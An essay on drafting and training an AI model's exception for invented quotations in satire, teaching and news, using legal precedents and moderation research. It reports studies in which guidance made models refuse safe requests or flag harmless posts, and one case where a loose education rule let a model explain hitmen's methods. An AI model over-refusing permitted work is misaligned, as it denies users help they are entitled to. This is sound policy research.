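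Another example keeps a model from learning that any framing justifies an exception. A user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join the terrorist group ISIS. The wrong answer disowns the group's views and then supplies the pamphlet. OpenAI labels this as disallowed "even with a disclaimer". Unlike the critical explanation in the first example, the disclaimer doesn't change what the text does, and the pamphlet could still be used to recruit people. Similarly, putting "this is satire" above an invented quotation may not make the quotation any less believable.

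Anthropic's constitution for Claude also mixes different forms of guidance. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the international lawyer Yuval Shany finds many examples of decisions in it, along with ranked priorities, hard constraints, and a division between strong and weak duties. Ranking is a useful addition to a standard because a model can't determine from an unranked list of considerations which should take priority.

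### OpenAI's account of its rubrics and examples

In its March 2026 account, OpenAI explains why it doesn't leave all of this to the model's intelligence. Specific guidance makes a model's answers to similar requests more consistent, and greater intelligence doesn't settle how to trade off conflicting values. A model told only to be "helpful and safe" would decide for itself which content to refuse, and people would have no written rules to debate.

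OpenAI's decision rubrics are meant to make choices consistent "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule". OpenAI's example is its guidance on side effects, under which a model should minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal, avoid bad surprises and prefer steps it can undo, while balancing these against finishing the task quickly and well. The model can usually assess these four factors because they concern its own conduct. A rubric for satire is harder to write because the model would have to predict how readers will react.

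OpenAI's worked examples usually pair a compliant answer with a violation. OpenAI includes only a few and covers rarer situations in its tests. It believes a good example shows a difficult conflict and a clear way to resolve it, without complications that might obscure the point. A good example also shows the right tone, which is hard to describe in a rule. OpenAI says its staff can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to see where they disagree.

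The newest examples may not meet this standard. Mowshowitz complains that many of those added in October 2026 have "overdetermined answers" and fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases. An answer is overdetermined when several reasons would each be enough to produce it. Suppose a specification approves a parody speech that is absurd, carries a label and mocks a serving prime minister. This example doesn't show whether the model should approve a speech with only two of those features. Such examples do little harm, but they take up space that a harder case could fill.

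### Satire

American copyright law treats mocking a work differently from using the work to mock something else. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the rap group 2 Live Crew had borrowed the opening line and bass riff of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Supreme Court explained that a parody has to imitate its target to make its point, whereas satire "can stand on its own two feet" and so needs to justify the borrowing. Satire can still be fair use, because the Court treated the target of the joke as one consideration among several, including whether the new work might replace the old one in the market. The Court also declined to consider whether the parody was in good taste.

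Beebe's count showed that courts have since found fair use in nearly every case where a claim of parody succeeded. But the test doesn't transfer directly to invented quotations, because the satirist is borrowing a person's name and authority rather than a song. It is still useful to ask whether the joke needs this particular person. A speech that mocks the prime minister's record has to feature the prime minister. But if a sketch makes fun of tax advisers by having a film star recommend a ridiculous tax scheme, a fictional star would work just as well.

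Facebook faced a related problem with the "Two Buttons" meme, in which a sweating cartoon figure can't decide which of two buttons to press. In December 2020, a user posted a version with the Turkish flag in place of the figure's face. The buttons were labelled with the claims that the Armenian genocide was a lie and that the Armenians were terrorists who had deserved it. Facebook removed the post as hate speech. The user was mocking the Turkish government for holding both positions, but a moderator who read only the buttons would have seen two hateful claims.

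The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews such decisions, overturned the removal in May 2021. A minority of its members thought the user's critical intent wasn't clear enough, even though the Board had far more time and information than an ordinary moderator. The Board also found that Facebook had an exception for satire that was missing from its public rules, and recommended publishing it. Facebook then did so. The published exception applies only if the post satirises the offending element itself, or attributes that element to someone else in order to mock or criticise it.

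That condition is worth copying because a comic sketch can contain a deadpan line, such as "I knew about the payments", that isn't funny and readers would believe. The exception should depend on the invented quotation, not on whether the sketch as a whole is funny.

The closed list suggested earlier for satire could read:

> The model may invent a quotation for a serving national office-holder if the main thing the speaker announces could not happen.

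The standard needs a few questions:

> The model may invent a quotation for satire. It should consider whether a reader who had never heard of the speaker would recognise the joke, whether the joke is about the speaker's own public conduct, and whether any sentence would mislead people if someone posted it on its own.

The speech about the finance minister's dog can be the decided example. The model should write it because the joke is about the minister's job and no reader would believe it.

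The prime minister's declaration of war on the weather is a clear case, and all three forms permit it.

A resignation speech is much harder to judge. Suppose a user asks for a sober speech in which a serving prime minister resigns, and the joke is that the reasons given are honest for once. A model following the closed list would refuse. Under the decided example, the joke is about the job but readers might believe it, so half of the stated reason applies and a model could argue for either answer. Under the standard, the joke has the right target, but a stranger might miss it, and the line "I am resigning tonight" could cause real trouble if quoted on its own.

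The best answer is to use the tie-breaker and change the content. The prime minister could resign in the first sentence to make way for the office cat, and then give the same honest reasons. The joke can still be deadpan. Jonathan Swift kept a sober tone when he proposed that the Irish poor sell their children as food, and relied on the proposal itself to show that he was joking.

The closed list can also permit too much. For example, a speech might have the prime minister abolish Thursday, which is election day, and tell everyone to vote on Friday. The list would permit the speech because nobody can abolish Thursday. The standard would catch the sentence about voting on Friday only if the model assessed that sentence on its own. The limit on false voting instructions is more reliable because it applies before either the list or the standard.

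### Education

*Marcus v. Rowley*, which a federal appeal court decided in 1983, shows that copying for a genuine teaching purpose can still fall outside fair use. Eloise Marcus had written a booklet on cake decorating. Shirley Rowley, a home economics teacher, copied 11 pages of it into a 24-page booklet and made 15 copies for her class. She made no profit, but the court ruled against her, partly because her booklet served the same purpose as the original and would have met the same need.

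So the court considered what the copied pages did in the lesson rather than stopping at the label "teaching". An exception for invented quotations can similarly depend on what students will learn from invented words that they couldn't learn from real ones. In a debate exercise, the leaders may never have answered each other's arguments directly, so a script can bring together positions that exist only in separate speeches.

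YouTube has a broad exception of this kind for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic (EDSA) content. A video that would otherwise break its rules may stay up if it has enough context. For example, a history lesson can include footage of a massacre if it explains what the footage shows and why. For some kinds of content, YouTube requires this context to be in the video's images or sound, and warns that a title or description may not be enough. The exception depends on the video, so the uploader doesn't have to be a teacher.

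Context placed inside a video stays there when someone copies the video elsewhere. A worksheet heading is more like a video's title, because a student can photograph the lines below it and leave it out. Starting every speech in a debate script with "Student playing the opposition leader" is therefore safer than printing "classroom exercise" once at the top. Someone could still delete the labels, but an innocent screenshot would usually include them.

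The closed list for education could be:

> The model may invent lines for a living politician in a classroom debate if each line restates a position the politician has taken in public and the script gives the line to a student playing that politician.

The standard is broader:

> The model may invent a quotation for teaching, whether or not the user is a teacher. It should consider what learners can gain from invented words but not from real ones, whether the words misrepresent the person being quoted, and whether the text would still look like an exercise if someone copied only part of it.

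The rent control debate can serve as the decided example:

> A user asks for a script of a classroom debate on rent control between two living party leaders. The model should write it, using positions the leaders have taken in public and labelling each speaker as a student playing a part. The script lets students practise answering the arguments, and nobody is likely to mistake it for a record of a real debate.

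Another user is preparing a lesson on misinformation and wants ten quotations from the health minister, five real and five invented, so that students can practise spotting the fakes. The fakes have to be convincing and unlabelled for the exercise to work. A third user is learning French without a teacher and wants a dialogue in which two living chefs argue about whether onions belong in an omelette.

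| Request | Closed list | Standard | Decided example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control debate | Write it | Write it | Write it |
| Spot-the-fake worksheet | Refuse | Change it | Unclear |
| Chefs' argument in French | Refuse | Write it | Probably write it |

The worksheet is the borderline case. It has a good educational purpose, and students need false quotations to practise on, but they don't need new ones because fact-checkers have already exposed plenty. The model should offer a worksheet that uses those, with an answer sheet explaining how people found out each one was false. If the teacher needs a fresh set, a fictional minister with a short invented record would work, although students couldn't then practise searching for the original source.

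The decided example is hard to apply to this request because the two look so similar. Both involve a classroom, a living politician and words the politician never said. A model that relies on those similarities will write the fake statements. If it applies the stated reason instead, it will detect that the worksheet is meant to pass for a record of real statements, at least for a few minutes.

The example of the chefs shows the opposite problem. Their argument is harmless and would help someone learn French, but the closed list doesn't allow it because neither chef is a politician and there is no class.

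### News

*The Nation*'s 1979 article on President Ford's unpublished memoirs was about 2,250 words long. At least 300 of those words were copied from the memoirs, including some about his decision to pardon Richard Nixon. *Time* had agreed to pay $25,000 to print an excerpt first. After the article appeared, *Time* cancelled the deal and withheld the half it still owed, and the memoirs' publisher sued *The Nation*.

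The Supreme Court ruled for the publisher in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). Anyone could report the facts in President Ford's memoirs, but *The Nation* was not entitled to copy his wording. The Court wrote that copyright would be an empty promise if people could avoid it "merely by dubbing the infringement a fair use 'news report'". Justice Brennan, one of three dissenters, pointed out that the quoted words were a tiny part of a manuscript of about 200,000 words, but the majority gave more weight to the fact that they came from the heart of the book.

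Copyright law and the rule on invented quotations protect different things, but the distinction between facts and wording is useful for both. The reporter on the airport strike can state, without quoting anyone, that passengers waited nine hours and that the airport hasn't yet commented, if those things are true. An invented apology would add no facts and would mislead readers into thinking the chief executive had spoken.

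Under its newsworthiness allowance, Meta, which owns Facebook, could leave up a post that broke its rules if the public interest in seeing it outweighed the risk of harm. The company considered factors such as whether the country was at war or holding an election, and whether the post concerned politics. It did not presume that a post was newsworthy just because it came from a politician or news outlet. Meta recorded only 68 of these allowances between June 2021 and June 2022, 13 of them for posts by politicians.

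That is a very small number for a service with billions of users. Ordinary moderators couldn't grant the allowance and had to pass possible cases to a specialist team. A vague balancing test may work well enough when a few experts apply it to a few hard cases, but an AI model has to apply its exceptions immediately, to every request. Meta's practice therefore gives little reason to trust a model with the same test.

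There is also a more basic difference. The public has an interest in seeing a president's offensive post because the president really wrote it. Nobody has the same interest in reading an apology that the chief executive never made. The news exception for invented quotations should therefore be narrow, like the closed list already proposed for it:

> In a news story, the model may invent a quotation only if the speaker is fictional or the quotation includes a statement that it is a placeholder.

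A standard would allow a little more:

> In a news story, the model may include a fake quote from a named person if the story needs it and the same sentence tells readers it is fake. The model should consider how much harm it would do if someone copied the quote on its own.

The strike story supplies the decided example:

Suppose a reporter asks a model to write an apology from a named airport chief executive to complete a story about a strike. The model should write the story with a marked placeholder for the quotation, because readers treat quotation marks in the news as a record of what someone said, and the reporter can ask the chief executive for a real comment.

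Under all three forms, the model writes the reporter's story but leaves a gap where the apology should be. A harder request comes from someone who claims to work in the airport's press office and wants to draft an apology for the chief executive to approve. Press officers routinely write many of the quotations in press releases, and the person quoted often changes little or nothing. Refusing would be silly if the claim is true, but the model can't check it, and a hoaxer could make the same claim.

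The closed list works well here if the drafter interprets "placeholder" to include a draft. The model can write the full apology and put "draft, not yet approved" inside the quotation marks, which a real press officer can delete in a few seconds. The standard is less clear, because a model might accept that the chief executive will approve the words and so leave out the label. The decided example concerns a reporter, and its advice to ask for a real comment makes little sense for someone whose job is to write one. A second example, about a press officer, would fix that.

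The forms differ most on fact-checking. Suppose a fake apology from the chief executive is spreading online, and a reporter asks for an article that quotes it and explains that it is false. The standard permits this, since readers need to know which quotation the article is about. The reason in the decided example also supports helping, because the article tells readers that the words aren't a record of anything. But if the model applies the closed list to any quotation that somebody invented, it has to refuse, because the chief executive is real and the fake isn't a placeholder. It would then fail to help correct the kind of fake quotation that the rule is meant to prevent.

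The drafter can fix the list by adding an entry for false quotations already in circulation, provided that the model labels the quotation false in the same sentence. The reporter should have to supply the quotation, just as the user supplies the text under OpenAI's exception for transforming a user's own text. Otherwise, someone could ask the model to "debunk" a fake that doesn't exist yet, and the model would have to invent it.

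## Selecting decided examples and supplying them to the model

One decided example for each purpose is of limited use. The example about a reporter gave poor guidance on a press officer, and the rent control debate looked too much like a worksheet of fake quotations. A developer who wants more examples has to choose them and decide how the model will find and use them.

### How a precedent guides a later decision

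A precedent has facts, a result and a reason. In the finance minister example, the facts are a minister's speech about a dog that ate the budget, and the result is that the model should write the speech. The reason is that no reader would believe it and the joke is about the minister's job. If the next user wants a speech in which the transport minister announces that a cow has bought the railway, most of the facts are different, but the reason still applies, so the model should follow the example.

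Now suppose the finance minister announces that he has left the budget on a train. The speaker, format and subject are the same as before, but officials do lose papers, so a reader might believe it. Lawyers would "distinguish" the dog speech, which means showing that the new case differs from the precedent in a way that matters to the reason for the earlier decision. The precedent still stands, but it doesn't settle the new case.

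Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes judges as working in much this way. A judge starts with the statute, looks for a pattern in earlier decisions, extends it to the new facts and gives reasons that later judges can use. If the precedents support several answers equally well, the judge chooses one on grounds such as justice or policy.

### The case for examples, and the rules that fit them

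Caputo compares a model told to be fair with one given a set of decisions that people consider fair. The first applies whatever meaning of "fair" it learned from its training data. The second also relies on that meaning, but it has to find a pattern in the decisions. The developer who chose those decisions should therefore be better able to predict what the model will do.

This is plausible, but a vague principle can also work well. Caputo cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which a model behaved quite well when its only principle was roughly to do what is good for humanity. The researchers also found that specific principles gave them more control, and warned that the general one left the model to decide what it meant.

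Examples also let people agree on an answer without agreeing on a theory. The law professor Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorised". A satirist might approve the dog speech because mocking ministers is valuable, while a press lawyer might approve it because it harms nobody. Writing down a reason loses some of this advantage, since the two may then argue about the reason. It helps to choose a modest one, such as "no reader would think the speech was real", which both can accept without settling what free expression is for.

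The main objection is that many rules fit the same set of decisions. Suppose four yes-or-no facts might matter: whether the speaker is a politician, whether the words are believable, whether the text is for a news story and whether it carries a label. That makes 16 kinds of request. A rule can permit or refuse each kind, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Each decided example about a new kind of request halves the number that still fit, so six such examples leave 1,024 rules.

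Giving the reasons for decisions narrows down the possible rules much faster than giving the outcomes alone. If the reasons establish that only a speech's believability matters, four rules are possible: always permit, always refuse, permit only believable speeches, or permit only unbelievable ones. Two decisions, one permitting an unbelievable speech and one refusing a believable speech, then rule out all but the last.

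Caputo accepts the objection. He repeats Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike and different in infinitely many ways, and says the case-based methods developed so far can't determine which similarities a model will learn. Removing all doubt would require examples of almost every possible situation. He suggests combining examples with principles and letting the public debate which similarities should count, but he doesn't test either idea.

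### Choosing and writing the examples

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a process for building a collection of decided examples, which they illustrate with legal advice. They started with 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be. Twenty legal experts in six workshops then named facts that would change which kind of AI answer was appropriate, such as whether any players were children.

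Next, GPT-4 wrote new versions of a question, varying one of these facts. For the game company, the advertisers collected no data in one version, collected data but kept it to themselves in another, and shared it with the company in a third. In the last stage, members of the public rate possible answers, from a content warning to detailed advice, for appropriateness and harm. Feng and colleagues describe the process but do not measure whether it improves a model's decisions.

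The same process would work for invented quotations, with satirists, teachers and reporters as the experts. The first step is to collect requests near the boundary, since easy examples like those Mowshowitz criticised in OpenAI's document don't show where it lies. But the hardest cases aren't ideal either, because a case may make a weak precedent if it lacks key details or if people have no firm view on it, as Feng et al. warn. The best candidates are requests that colleagues disagree on at first but agree on after discussion.

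The collection should include permissions as well as refusals. People don't report a harmless joke that the model wrote, so someone has to look for permissions, especially in cases that resemble refused ones.

The most useful examples come in pairs that differ in one relevant fact and have different answers. Each pair shows where the exception stops applying and which fact makes the difference. It also helps to include pairs that differ only in a fact that shouldn't matter. If a case about a dog is changed to be about a cat and the answer stays the same, the model has some evidence that the kind of animal is irrelevant.

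The drafter then writes the reason, which should name the facts that decided the answer and any that might seem relevant but didn't affect it. For the dog speech, the drafter could add that the model should give the same answer if the speaker were an opposition leader. A model can help draft the reason, but it may make up details to justify a decision. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, found that a model made up far less when explaining its own decision than when given the correct answer to justify. They kept its explanation only if its decision was right.

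### Finding the closest examples

A model can't read thousands of examples with every request, so a retrieval system has to pick a few from a large collection. It usually does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The system computes the embedding of the new request and finds the examples whose embeddings are nearest to it.

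But an example can be similar in meaning to a new case without being relevant to it. The nearest example to a joke about the airport's chief executive may be the strike story, because both mention the same person. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025; first released in 2023) addresses this by checking whether each retrieved past case applies to the new one, then deriving the answer from those that do.

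Human participants and language models tested this approach on two tasks, using either written guidelines or the 15 nearest past cases. In one task, they decided whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. In the other, they predicted how toxic two groups of people with different experiences of online abuse would rate social media posts. In four of these five communities and groups, past cases raised accuracy by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and by 20.8 to 32.9 points for models. In the fifth, a Reddit forum called AmItheAsshole, the gains were smaller and not statistically significant.

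Simply showing people the past cases had much less effect. The human participants also made a final decision that didn't have to follow the cases they had marked as applicable. In the four groups that had benefited, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, with a gain of 20 points. Chen and Zhang didn't test free decisions with models, so it is uncertain whether a model also needs to be required to follow the cases it marks as applicable.

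These gains measure agreement with past practice, because the correct answers were decisions that the same communities and groups had already made. This gave past cases an advantage over guidelines, which may never have described that practice well. If a developer's examples contained a mistake, the model would reproduce it more consistently. Retrieval also needs enough cases to choose from. With only one or three, accuracy was erratic, and for one community it was still improving at ten.

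Yang and colleagues tested whether retrieving precedents helps models judge images that might break one of 11 content policies. Each precedent contained an image, a caption, the policy, the decision and the reason for it. They built the collection from only 16 images per policy. They compared prompts containing the most relevant precedents with prompts containing all 11 policies and their definitions. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms. With precedents instead of policy definitions, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.584 to 0.726 and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 0.569 to 0.691.

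Part of that gain may have come from the policy attached to each precedent. A model that receives a precedent about fraud has a strong hint to consider the fraud policy, while a model given all 11 policies has to work out which one is relevant. The results for individual policies fit this explanation to some extent. GPT-4o improved from 0.459 to 0.832 on illegal activity, which takes many forms, but slipped from 0.787 to 0.768 on sexual content, which is easier to recognise.

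### Examples against detailed instructions

Detailed instructions can work as well as examples at a much lower cost. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that they labelled by hand. One prompt contained about 3,000 words of policy, with definitions, principles and detailed rules. The other contained the definitions and selected earlier decisions by Bluesky's moderation service.

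On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 0.60 with the instructions and 0.59 with the examples. Only about 27 of those posts were harmful, so the two scores are effectively equal. The examples made labelling the full benchmark 2.7 times as expensive with Gemini 3.5 and 32 times as expensive with GPT-5.6. Much of the extra processing came from images in the examples, so short written examples about satire should cost far less. The Qwen models did worse with examples than with instructions.

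The choice of examples strongly affected how often models wrongly flagged harmless posts. Across ten models, Majumdar and colleagues found a false alarm rate of 13.6% with examples typical of each kind of violation, 17.2% with random examples, and 28.7% with the examples closest to the post under review. False alarms for rudeness alone rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with the closest ones. This is a concern for anyone who plans to retrieve the closest cases.

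The mix of examples probably explains much of this. The collection supplied ten posts for each kind of violation but only ten safe posts in total, all from verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies. When the model judged a crude but harmless joke, it was therefore given ten similar posts that Bluesky had labelled rude, but no crude jokes that were allowed. The examples also didn't include reasons, so the model had to infer what made each post a violation.

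*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, which return a choice or a probability instead of written text. On a text version of the same Bluesky collection, Jev's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7% when it was given the five closest posts, whether safe or unsafe. The models and the pool of examples both differed from those in the first experiment, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that close examples are harmful mainly when they are all violations.

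Mazzoni and Failla also tested whether precedents help a model that already has the full written rules. The model had to name the rule that a post broke or say that it broke none:

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and five precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and five precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Wider set of Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
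| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

With precedents, Jev named the right rule for 62.3% of violations in the six large communities, up from 37.1%. It got better at telling the rules apart and still cleared innocent comments about as often as before. The gain on the wider set is less impressive than it looks, because half of those comments broke no rule, so a system that always answered "no violation" would score 50%.

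Precedents helped Laya little on Reddit and sometimes made it much less accurate. In a separate test on offensive tweets, they reduced its accuracy from 74.5% to 52.9%. A developer therefore can't assume that a collection that helped one model will help another. The mix and order of the examples matter too. Mazzoni and Failla cite earlier research in which models tended to give the answer that was most common among their examples, or the answer from the last example.

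For invented quotations, it seems best to give the model the written exception and a few close examples, including at least one permission and one refusal. The model should check whether each example's reason applies, set aside those it can distinguish, and follow the rest if they agree. If the remaining examples conflict, or none remain, it should apply the standard. Chen and Zhang assessed each retrieved case in a separate prompt, so using their exact method with ten examples would add ten model calls to every request.

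### When one good set replaces another

An experiment in *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) suggests that correct examples are not interchangeable, although everything above assumes they are. Rhodes asked four models (two versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) whether a fixed procedure could check each of a set of conditions, or whether the condition needed judgement. The conditions came from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, an American financial regulator. A computer can check that a firm has kept its logs for 24 months, for example, but not that a disclosure is adequate.

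When the models were given a short definition of the two categories, at least one model disagreed with the others on 65% of the AI Act conditions and 52% of the FINRA ones. Rhodes then added a four-step procedure, five rules about the boundary and eight worked examples, which reduced disagreement to 34% and 32%. Finally, he replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones and left the rest of the text unchanged.

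| | First eight examples | Second eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed conditions on which the models now agreed | 71 | 58 |
| Agreed answer was correct | 41 (57.7%) | 44 (75.9%) |
| Agreed answer was wrong | 30 | 14 |

Changing the examples changed which conditions were settled as well as how often the models were right. Rhodes reports an overlap of 63.3% between the conditions the two sets settled, which works out to 50 settled by both sets out of 79 settled by at least one.

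Agreement among the models was a poor sign of accuracy. When they agreed under the short definition, they were right 88.8% of the time, far more often than when the longer instructions led them to agree. This is partly because the disputed conditions were harder. On the first 71 of these, the longer instructions did improve on the models' earlier majority vote, which was right 49.3% of the time, but always answering "a fixed procedure can check it" would have been right 74.6% of the time. The added guidance seems to have made the models cautious, since in nearly all their errors (29 of 30 with the first set and all 14 with the second) they wrongly said that a condition needed judgement.

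The 18-point gap is less certain than the change in which conditions the examples settled. The two accuracy figures cover different groups of conditions, and the second group may have been easier. Another language model supplied the correct answers for these conditions, and Rhodes tried only two sets of examples, on models that are now old. Sorting legal conditions is also a different task from answering requests. Even so, the result is worrying because a careful reviewer would have approved either set of examples.

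A developer can guard against this by having two people write separate sets of examples for the same exception, then testing the model on the same requests with each set. If the two sets lead to different answers to a request, the written exception doesn't settle it, and the developer should agree on an answer and add an example for it. The developer should also compare the answers from both sets with people's answers, since a model can be consistently wrong. With retrieval from a large collection, the answers might depend less on any particular eight examples, but Rhodes didn't test that.

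### Six examples for invented quotations

A first set for the running example could consist of three pairs, one for each purpose:

| Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A speech in which the finance minister announces that his dog has eaten the budget | Write it | No reader would think it was real, and the joke is about his public job |
| The same speech, except that he has left the budget on a train | Change it so that a stranger would see the joke, for example by having the train demand amendments | Officials do lose papers, so readers could believe the original |
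| A classroom debate on rent control between two living party leaders, with each speaker labelled as a student playing a part | Write it, using positions the leaders have taken in public | Students practise real arguments and learn nothing false about either leader |
| The same debate, except that one leader admits the policy is a favour to landlords, which that leader has never said | Write the debate without the admission | Students could take the admission for the leader's real view, despite the labels |
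| A news story on the airport strike with an invented apology from the chief executive | Write the story with a marked placeholder | Readers treat quotation marks in the news as a record of what someone said |
| A news story on the strike that exposes a fake apology already spreading online, which the reporter supplies | Write it, and call the apology false in the same sentence | Readers learn that the chief executive never said it |

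The two requests in each pair have the same purpose and involve the same people, but only one should be granted. A model that looks only at the purpose or the speaker must treat both alike, so it gets one wrong in every pair.

A biased set doesn't have this protection. Suppose the developer builds one from complaints. It contains the train speech, the false admission, the strike apology, and three more requests the model shouldn't fulfil as asked: the prime minister's sober resignation speech, the worksheet of fake quotations from the health minister, and an invented denial from a bank's chief executive for a news story.

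Another developer includes three permissions and three refusals, which sounds balanced. The permissions are the dog speech, the rent control debate and the prime minister's declaration of war on the weather. The refusals are all invented quotations for news stories, from the heads of an airport, a bank and a supermarket. The table shows how many examples in each set fit four rules that a model might learn:

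| Rule | Set built from complaints | Politicians and business leaders | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never write what the user asked for | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Write it only if the speaker is a politician | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Write it unless it is for a news story | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Write it unless it would mislead readers about what the person said or thinks | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

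The last rule is the intended one, and it fits all three sets. But a model could also get full marks on the complaints by refusing everything, including the dog speech. It could get full marks on the second set by allowing only requests that name a politician. It would then write the train speech as requested and refuse the sketch in which the airport's chief executive apologises to the clouds. Only the three pairs eliminate all three wrong rules.

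The pairs also help with requests that resemble more than one example. Suppose a journalism tutor wants a mock report on the airport strike for trainees to edit, including an invented apology from the real chief executive. The strike story is the closest example by subject, but the reason given for that decision concerns readers who take a report as fact, and the trainees know this one is an exercise. The debate example is closer in purpose, and its labels kept the exercise recognisable. The model should therefore write the apology and put "invented for a training exercise" inside the quotation marks.

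Six examples still leave large gaps. Every speaker is a minister, a party leader or the head of an airport, so none of the examples covers private citizens. Suppose a user wants a comic retirement speech in which a named colleague confesses to stealing the office biscuits. This is only partly like the dog speech, because it wouldn't alarm anyone either, but the colleague has no public job to joke about. The next pair should probably be about that colleague, with a harmless confession in one request and a believable accusation of theft in the other.

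## Training a model to apply the exception

Written rules and retrieved examples take up space in every prompt. Training can instead teach a model to apply the exception even when the prompt doesn't include its text.

The simplest method is to train on requests paired with the right answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that a model then has to infer the rule from the examples, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundary unclear. Earlier methods based on a written text, including Anthropic's, used the text to produce or judge answers but never showed it to the model in training. OpenAI instead taught its policies directly to its o-series models, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer.

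### From written text to trained behaviour

Applied to invented quotations, the method has four steps:

1. **Produce requests.** The developer collects or generates requests for satire, lessons and news stories, some that the exception permits and some that it doesn't.
2. **Have a model reason over the text.** The developer puts the exception in the model's instructions. For the speech about the finance minister's dog, the model might reason that the exception covers jokes a stranger would recognise, that no reader would believe this one, and that it should write the speech.
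3. **Grade the results.** A grader that can read the exception scores them, and the developer discards the poor ones.
4. **Train on the rest.** The developer first deletes the exception from the instructions. The reasoning still refers to it, so the model learns to recall the exception unprompted. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model answers requests, the grader scores the answers against the text, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

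Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand, so a developer who rewrites the exception can quickly generate new training data. However, the model also learns the grader's mistakes.

OpenAI reports that o1, its first full reasoning model, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because o1 also reasons before answering and GPT-4o doesn't.

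Other researchers have since adapted the method for open models. *STAR-1* (2025) provides written policies for eight categories of harm and about 1,000 training examples. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a stronger model reasons over the policies and a weaker model trains on the result. The weaker model would presumably learn the stronger model's interpretation of a word like "satire".

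### Detailed rules against short rules with cases

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model should reason over detailed rules or over a few short rules with illustrative cases. The detailed rules defined 12 categories of harm and included defaults and style guidelines. One of the short rules was to reflect on social norms and the law.

They tried both in the prompt of three models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model. They then trained the two smaller models on 500 requests, with reasoning that each model had produced from one text or the other. The table gives harm scores on 313 harmful requests, where a higher score means a more informative answer:

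| Model and method | No added rules | Detailed rules | Short rules with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, in the prompt | 0.64 | 2.28 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, in the prompt | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Deepthought-8B, in the prompt | 7.02 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, in training | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Deepthought-8B, in training | 7.02 | 2.12 | 0.32 |

Short rules with cases did better every time, and also worked better when attackers disguised their requests. But the differences after training were small in absolute terms. Llama 3 8B complied with about six of the 313 requests after training on detailed rules, and about one after training on cases.

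Jin and colleagues also used XSTest, a set of 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. Detailed rules in the prompt made all three models less helpful on these requests, perhaps because a long list of dangers draws attention to alarming words. Training reduced helpfulness less than prompting did, and training on cases reduced it less than training on detailed rules. After training on cases, Llama 3 8B still answered fewer of the safe requests (85.2%, down from 88.0%), as did Deepthought-8B (86.6%, down from 88.8%). Training on bare refusals brought the harm score to zero in both models but made them much less helpful.

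A version with reinforcement learning raised the shares to 89.1% for Llama and 91.2% for Deepthought, about three and six requests more than the original models. The training rewarded refusals with reasoning, gave nothing for bare refusals, and penalised compliance. All the training requests were harmful, so the models were never rewarded for correctly allowing a request. A separate penalty for drifting too far from the original model probably did much to keep the models helpful.

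The detailed rules included an open-ended exception for educational and historical discussion. In one printed example, Llama 3 8B received these rules and a question about the assassination techniques of professional hitmen. It classified the question as breaking no rule and offered an "informative and educational" answer. With the short rules, it noted that the user might have an educational purpose but still refused. One example can't show how often this happens, but a loose education exception could plausibly make the rule ineffective in this way.

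These results are weak evidence for choosing cases over rules in a current model. The models tested are small and date from 2024, and newer ones follow long instructions far better. The text with cases is also much shorter, so the comparison changes two things at once. Jin and colleagues didn't test the short rules without cases, which might have done just as well. And a training set made up of requests the model should refuse can't show whether cases teach it when to say yes. For invented quotations, the exception and its examples fit on a page or two, so a developer can use both and include plenty of permitted requests.

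### Generating training data from a specification

In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) automatically generate training data from OpenAI's Model Spec. They label each rule for several properties, including whether it has exceptions, and draw sets of 8 to 13 rules, each set serving as a small specification. One model then writes requests designed to make another model break a rule. When a request succeeds, they pair the rule-breaking answer with a compliant answer to the same request, which the model being trained writes while shown the rules. Training on these pairs makes the compliant answers more likely and the rule-breaking ones less likely.

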